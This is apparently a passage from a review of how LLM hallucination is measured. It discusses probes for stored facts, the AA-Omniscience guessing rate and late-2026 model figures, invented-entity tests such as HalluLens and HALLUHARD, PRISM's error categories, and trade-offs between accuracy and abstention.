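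These steps make memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but the probe could have learned other clues. Its right examples were the model's most probable answers, kept only when they exactly matched the database. Its wrong examples were sampled with a lot of randomness. A probe that had only learned to recognise the form of names in the database would give high scores to the expected answers that Gekhman and colleagues added by hand, since those came from the same database. Adding answers that are correct for other questions of the same kind would test this, because they have the same form but are wrong for the question asked.

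Ruscio and Thompson (2026) use such decoys in another paper, *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They looked for the first token of the right answer in the middle layers of small open models, and required it to score higher than the first tokens of answers to similar questions. They read the activations in three ways, including with a trained probe, which they compared with a probe trained on random labels. In a substantial share of failures, the right token outscored the decoys, so it was readable even though the model chose another.

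Even so, they call such answers "decodable" rather than known, because reasonable tests give different results about which facts are available. They also raised the internal support for the right first token to the level typical of successful answers. In most of the models, this made the right token rank first in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. A readable first token is therefore weaker evidence than a complete answer.

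Their paper also shows how easily such measurements go wrong. An earlier version rescaled the final activations twice, which distorted several numbers and one conclusion. The reconstructed first choice matched the model's real one in 16% to 88% of cases before the correction, depending on the model, and in 96% to 100% after it.

### Where the right answer ranks in a confident error

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 0.95 per token. These were rare in base models and at least ten times as common after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. For Llama 3.1 8B, their number rose from 38 to 596 on 22,267 questions.

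For 500 such errors in each of two models, they recorded where the first token of the right answer ranked among all the tokens the model could have written:

| Model | Questions | Median rank | In the top 5 | Below the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 46% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 42 | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen-8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 56% | 6% |
| Qwen-8B | PopQA | 16 | 28% | 19% |

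Huang and colleagues use TriviaQA for common facts and PopQA for rare ones. They infer that the models retain the common facts even when they answer incorrectly, but have gaps in their knowledge of the rare ones. The ranks fit that explanation, but the two datasets also differ in wording and in the kinds of answers they require. Comparing popular and obscure subjects within PopQA would better isolate the effect of rarity.

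A high rank also doesn't prove that the model has the fact. Mistral chooses from 32,768 tokens, so even rank 42 is in the top 0.13%. A model could rank the first token of a common first name that high if it only knew that the answer must be a person. Decoys like Ruscio and Thompson's would show how much of the rank comes from such guessing.

Huang and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Given a random pair with one of each, the probes ranked them correctly 73% to 82% of the time. Huang and colleagues cite this in the main text as evidence that the activations don't retain the right answer, but in the appendix as proof that the truth can still be read from them. This result can't settle whether the right answer is stored, because a probe can detect that an answer is wrong without any information about the right one. Gekhman and colleagues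 avoid this problem by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question.

The accuracy figures in *The Alignment Paradox* also warrant some caution. One table gives the base version of Mistral-7B an accuracy of 52.3% on PopQA and TriviaQA together, but another gives it 28.5% on PopQA and 45.1% on TriviaQA, which cannot average to 52.3%.

### Which models researchers can examine

Outside researchers can read a model's activations only if its developer releases the weights, so most of this evidence comes from open models with under 15 billion parameters. Anthropic could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model. Outside evaluators of closed models have to use a model's behavior to infer what it has stored. WikiProfile does this by having the model complete a Wikipedia passage.

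Tracing is also slow. In 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding the traced components took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours per question, one person would need about 14 working weeks to examine one model's answers on the 191 films in ERBench's commonly known set. Probes are quicker to apply once trained, but each model needs its own, so a difference between two models' internal scores may partly reflect how well each probe works.

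## Tests of current models on questions they cannot answer

The most recent figures for commercial models come from a test that removes the questions a model can answer, rather than keeping only those, and measures how often the model guesses on the rest.

### Guesses as a share of missed questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 closed-book questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The company tried each question on models from many developers to keep the set difficult. Fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025, so more recent training data gives a model little advantage. The company prompts each model to answer only if it is confident, because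 abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies of each kind, then

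hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

"Guessing rate" is a clearer name for the first measure, because H already means wrong answers as a share of all questions, while the guessing rate excludes correct answers from the denominator.

A model can therefore have higher accuracy than another and fewer wrong answers, but still a higher guessing rate. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions and neither gives a partially correct answer:

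| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong | 120 | 180 |
| Abstained | 80 | 420 |
| H (wrong / all questions) | 12% | 18% |
| Wrong / attempted | 13% | 31% |
| Guessing rate (wrong / not right) | 60% | 30% |
| Omniscience Index | 68 | 22 |

Model A gives fewer false answers than model B to these 1,000 questions. But when A doesn't answer correctly, it is twice as likely as B to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

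Removing questions that a model answers correctly doesn't change its guessing rate. If an evaluator drops 300 questions that A answered correctly, A's accuracy falls from 80% to 71%, but its guessing rate stays at 60%. Artificial Analysis made a change of this kind in October 2026, when version 1.1 of the benchmark removed "saturated" questions, presumably those that most models now get right. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 3,000 questions remain. The removed questions probably resemble the commonly known ones that the other filters keep.

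### Late-2026 figures

On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported the newest guessing rates, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Shortly before GPT-6.2 came out, the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

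| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Guessing rate | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | at least about 65% | 59% | at most about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | at most about 49% | 4% | 2–4% |

The approximate figures follow from the published ones. The index is A − H in percentage points, and H is the guessing rate g multiplied by 1 − A, so

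A = (index / 100 + g) / (1 + g).

Carbon's index of 54 and guessing rate of 11% give an accuracy of (0.54 + 0.11) / (1 + 0.11), or about 59%. Opus 5.5 has an index of 48. Argon's index isn't among the top three, the lowest of which is 46, so its accuracy can't be above about 49%. Only the newer Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra, so Astra was at least as accurate as Opus 5.5.

The more accurate models in this group guess much more often when they miss a question. Unlike model A in the invented example, they also give more wrong answers in total.

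The guessing rate also affects overall rankings. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests, giving a weight of 10% to accuracy on these questions and 5% to avoiding guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the index partly to fewer hallucinations. In November, Carbon led Opus 5.5 by 60 points to 59. Carbon's lower guessing rate was worth about two points, so without that component Opus 5.5 would probably have been level or ahead.

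### Each model has a different remainder

The guessing rates are also measured on unequal question sets. The rate for Opus 5.5 covers the roughly 1,040 questions it missed, while Carbon's covers about 1,240 and Argon's more than 1,500. The questions a more knowledgeable model misses are harder, and it may guess on them more or less often than it would on easier ones. When two rates are as close as 59% and 50%, this could affect which model looks better.

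The number of opportunities to guess can't explain the gap between Opus 5.5 and Carbon. Carbon missed more questions, so it had more opportunities to guess, but it gave about 140 wrong answers against about 520 for Opus 5.5. For closer comparisons, an evaluator could score all the models only on questions that none of them answered correctly. This set would be the counterpart of the commonly known set and would also shrink as more models were added, but the strongest models would shrink it most.

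The measure covers questions for which the model didn't produce the answer, though Artificial Analysis describes it as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer. On WikiProfile, Gemini 3 Pro had stored most of the facts that it failed to recall even with thinking. Some of the wrong answers on AA-Omniscience are therefore probably errors on facts the model has stored, which a developer could correct by improving recall as well as by teaching the model to abstain.

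A high guessing rate can also result from sensible decisions. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to each of 1,000 questions, and this confidence is accurate. If it answers them all, it gets 900 right and 100 wrong. Its Omniscience Index is 80, but its guessing rate is 100% because it answered all 100 questions it missed instead of abstaining. If it abstains on everything, both figures are zero. A right answer adds as much to the index as a wrong one subtracts, so answering raises the expected index whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A developer who maximises the index may therefore produce a model with a high guessing rate.

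### Questions about things that don't exist

Evaluators can ask every model the same questions about invented entities, since no model can know the answers. They don't need to test what each model knows first, and a guess can't be right by luck. The only good reply is to abstain or to point out that the entity doesn't seem to exist.

For HalluLens, Bang and colleagues invent businesses, such as the Hong Kong bookstore described earlier, and also make new names by mixing parts of real ones. Models most often treated the invented businesses as real when they were set in moderately familiar places. Models can differ widely on tests of this kind, as Giordano and Razniewski found with their own invented names.

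Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, call abstention on non-existent entities "a clean test" of whether a model's statements are based on what it has stored. Their benchmark mostly tests whether models can support their claims with real sources during longer conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. But it also includes a small experiment that shows a limit of the abstention test.

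The experiment has 350 short questions. For the art and research questions, Fan and colleagues used the same templates for invented items and for real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains enough traces of a real artist to encourage a guess, but none of an invented one. With only 50 questions in each category, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the explanation is consistent with the components inside Gemma and Claude that respond to unfamiliar names.

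A model that recognises invented names may still guess about a little-known painter. Refusing every question also earns a perfect score on the test, so a model that abstains too readily can score too well. Bang and colleagues guard against this by also asking about real Wikipedia subjects and counting how often the model refuses those questions.

The effect of thinking differed between model families. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with thinking than without it, especially on obscure items, but Fan and colleagues found the opposite trend in DeepSeek's models. Each result therefore applies to the effort setting used, as in the table of late-2026 figures.

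### Separating missing knowledge from other causes

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by cause. A model may lack a fact, store a wrong or outdated version of it, combine correct facts badly, or ignore an instruction such as a length limit. PRISM has 9,448 items, with separate tasks for each cause.

To test for missing knowledge, Wu and colleagues use news reports and paper abstracts from March to November 2025, after the training cutoffs of most of the tested models. They also use invented entities and private information. The tasks for wrong stored knowledge include common misconceptions and people who are easily confused. In the reasoning tasks, the prompt contains the necessary facts, so a gap in memory shouldn't cause an error.

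These are the failure rates for four of the 24 models:

| Model | Missing knowledge | Wrong stored knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6% | 17.8% | 24.7% | 15.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% | 13.8% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 25.5% | 54.5% | 23.4% |

PRISM calls these hallucination rates, but each is 100% minus the model's score, so they also count incomplete answers and answers that break format rules. They aren't comparable with H or with the guessing rate. Of the 24 models, GPT-5.2 did best on missing knowledge and Gemini 3 Pro did best on reasoning, a difference that a single combined score would hide.

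PRISM does not fully separate the causes of hallucination, because it assigns a cause to each question without first testing what each model knows. About 41% of its missing-knowledge questions come from existing question sets, including SciQ, which covers school science, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Current models probably know many of those answers. The low failure rates on missing-knowledge questions may therefore partly reflect knowledge, though they are meant to show how well models cope without it. Conversely, a model can get a misconception question wrong because it never learned the correct fact.

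The categories are still useful for checking whether a remedy has side effects. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked mathematics problems, its failure rate on PRISM's mathematics tasks fell from 95% to 89%. But its failure rate rose from 12% to 30% for missing knowledge and from 43% to 67% for wrong stored knowledge.

### Should a test concentrate on obscure facts?

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) object that researchers often test remedies for hallucination on common misconceptions or familiar knowledge, which may hide how severe the problem is where training data are sparse. They prefer simple questions about very rare subjects, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*.

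Their objection applies even more strongly to a test that keeps only known facts. In the WACK experiments, such a test would have left out roughly nine tenths of Llama's errors on TriviaQA.

A hallucination rate measured only on obscure questions falls both when a model learns more obscure facts and when it admits more often that it doesn't know them, so the rate alone can't distinguish greater knowledge from greater honesty. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models knowing more, and little from models becoming better at recognising what they don't know.

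OpenAI's scores on AA-Omniscience broadly fit that argument. In November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a guessing rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of the questions wrongly. A year later, the share for GPT-6.2 Astra was at most about 21%. If only accuracy had changed, rising to 65%, the share would have fallen to 28%. If only the guessing rate had changed, it would have fallen to 36%. Greater knowledge therefore explains more than half of the improvement, whichever change we count first. The comparison is rough because version 1.1 of the benchmark has harder questions, which probably make the gain in knowledge look smaller than it was.

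Google's latest models fit this pattern less well. Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly but gave wrong answers to no more than about 4%, so wide knowledge can't be the main reason for its low error rate. On most of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it abstained or gave a partially correct answer.

A model that abstains more often will also withhold right answers if it can't tell them from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues measure how well a model can tell them apart as the chance that its confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. In the studies they reviewed, this score was mostly between 70% and 85%. They simulated a model with a score of 71% that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With a score of 85%, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

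Carbon's results suggest that a model can withhold a smaller share of its right answers. About 7% of Carbon's attempted answers were wrong, not counting partially correct ones, and it answered about 59% of all questions correctly. Even if it could have answered 75% correctly by attempting every question, like the simulated model, it withheld only a little over a fifth of its right answers. Nobody outside Google knows the true share, but an evaluator could estimate it by asking the same questions again with a prompt that requires an answer and comparing the two accuracies.

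Like Kim and colleagues, Yona and colleagues would call only confident errors hallucinations. But in AA-Omniscience, a wrong guess with a clear warning counts the same as a confident one, because the "not attempted" grade is only for replies that give no answer.

### Matching the score to the decision

Scores on known sets help a developer choose between adding knowledge and improving recall, or compare two models on familiar material. The guessing rate is more useful for a model connected to a search engine, because such a model needs to search instead of guessing. Jackson and colleagues suggest Claude 4.5 Haiku for this work. It answered only 16% of their questions correctly, but its guessing rate was 26%, one of the lowest at the time. Invented-entity tests suit services whose users may ask about a medicine or court case that doesn't exist. Developers of these services should also test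 real but obscure medicines and court cases, since models seem more likely to guess about them.

A person choosing a model to answer questions without search needs accuracy and H, measured on questions like their own. They also have to decide how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer is worth one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer costs w points, the average value of a reply is

A − w × H.

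The Omniscience Index sets w at 1, which puts Carbon ahead of Opus 5.5 by 54 to 48. Using the table's estimates, the two models tie when w is about 0.5. Someone who can quickly check each answer, and so loses little from a wrong one, may do better with Opus 5.5. For someone who will act on the answer without checking it, w is probably well above 1, so Carbon is the better choice.
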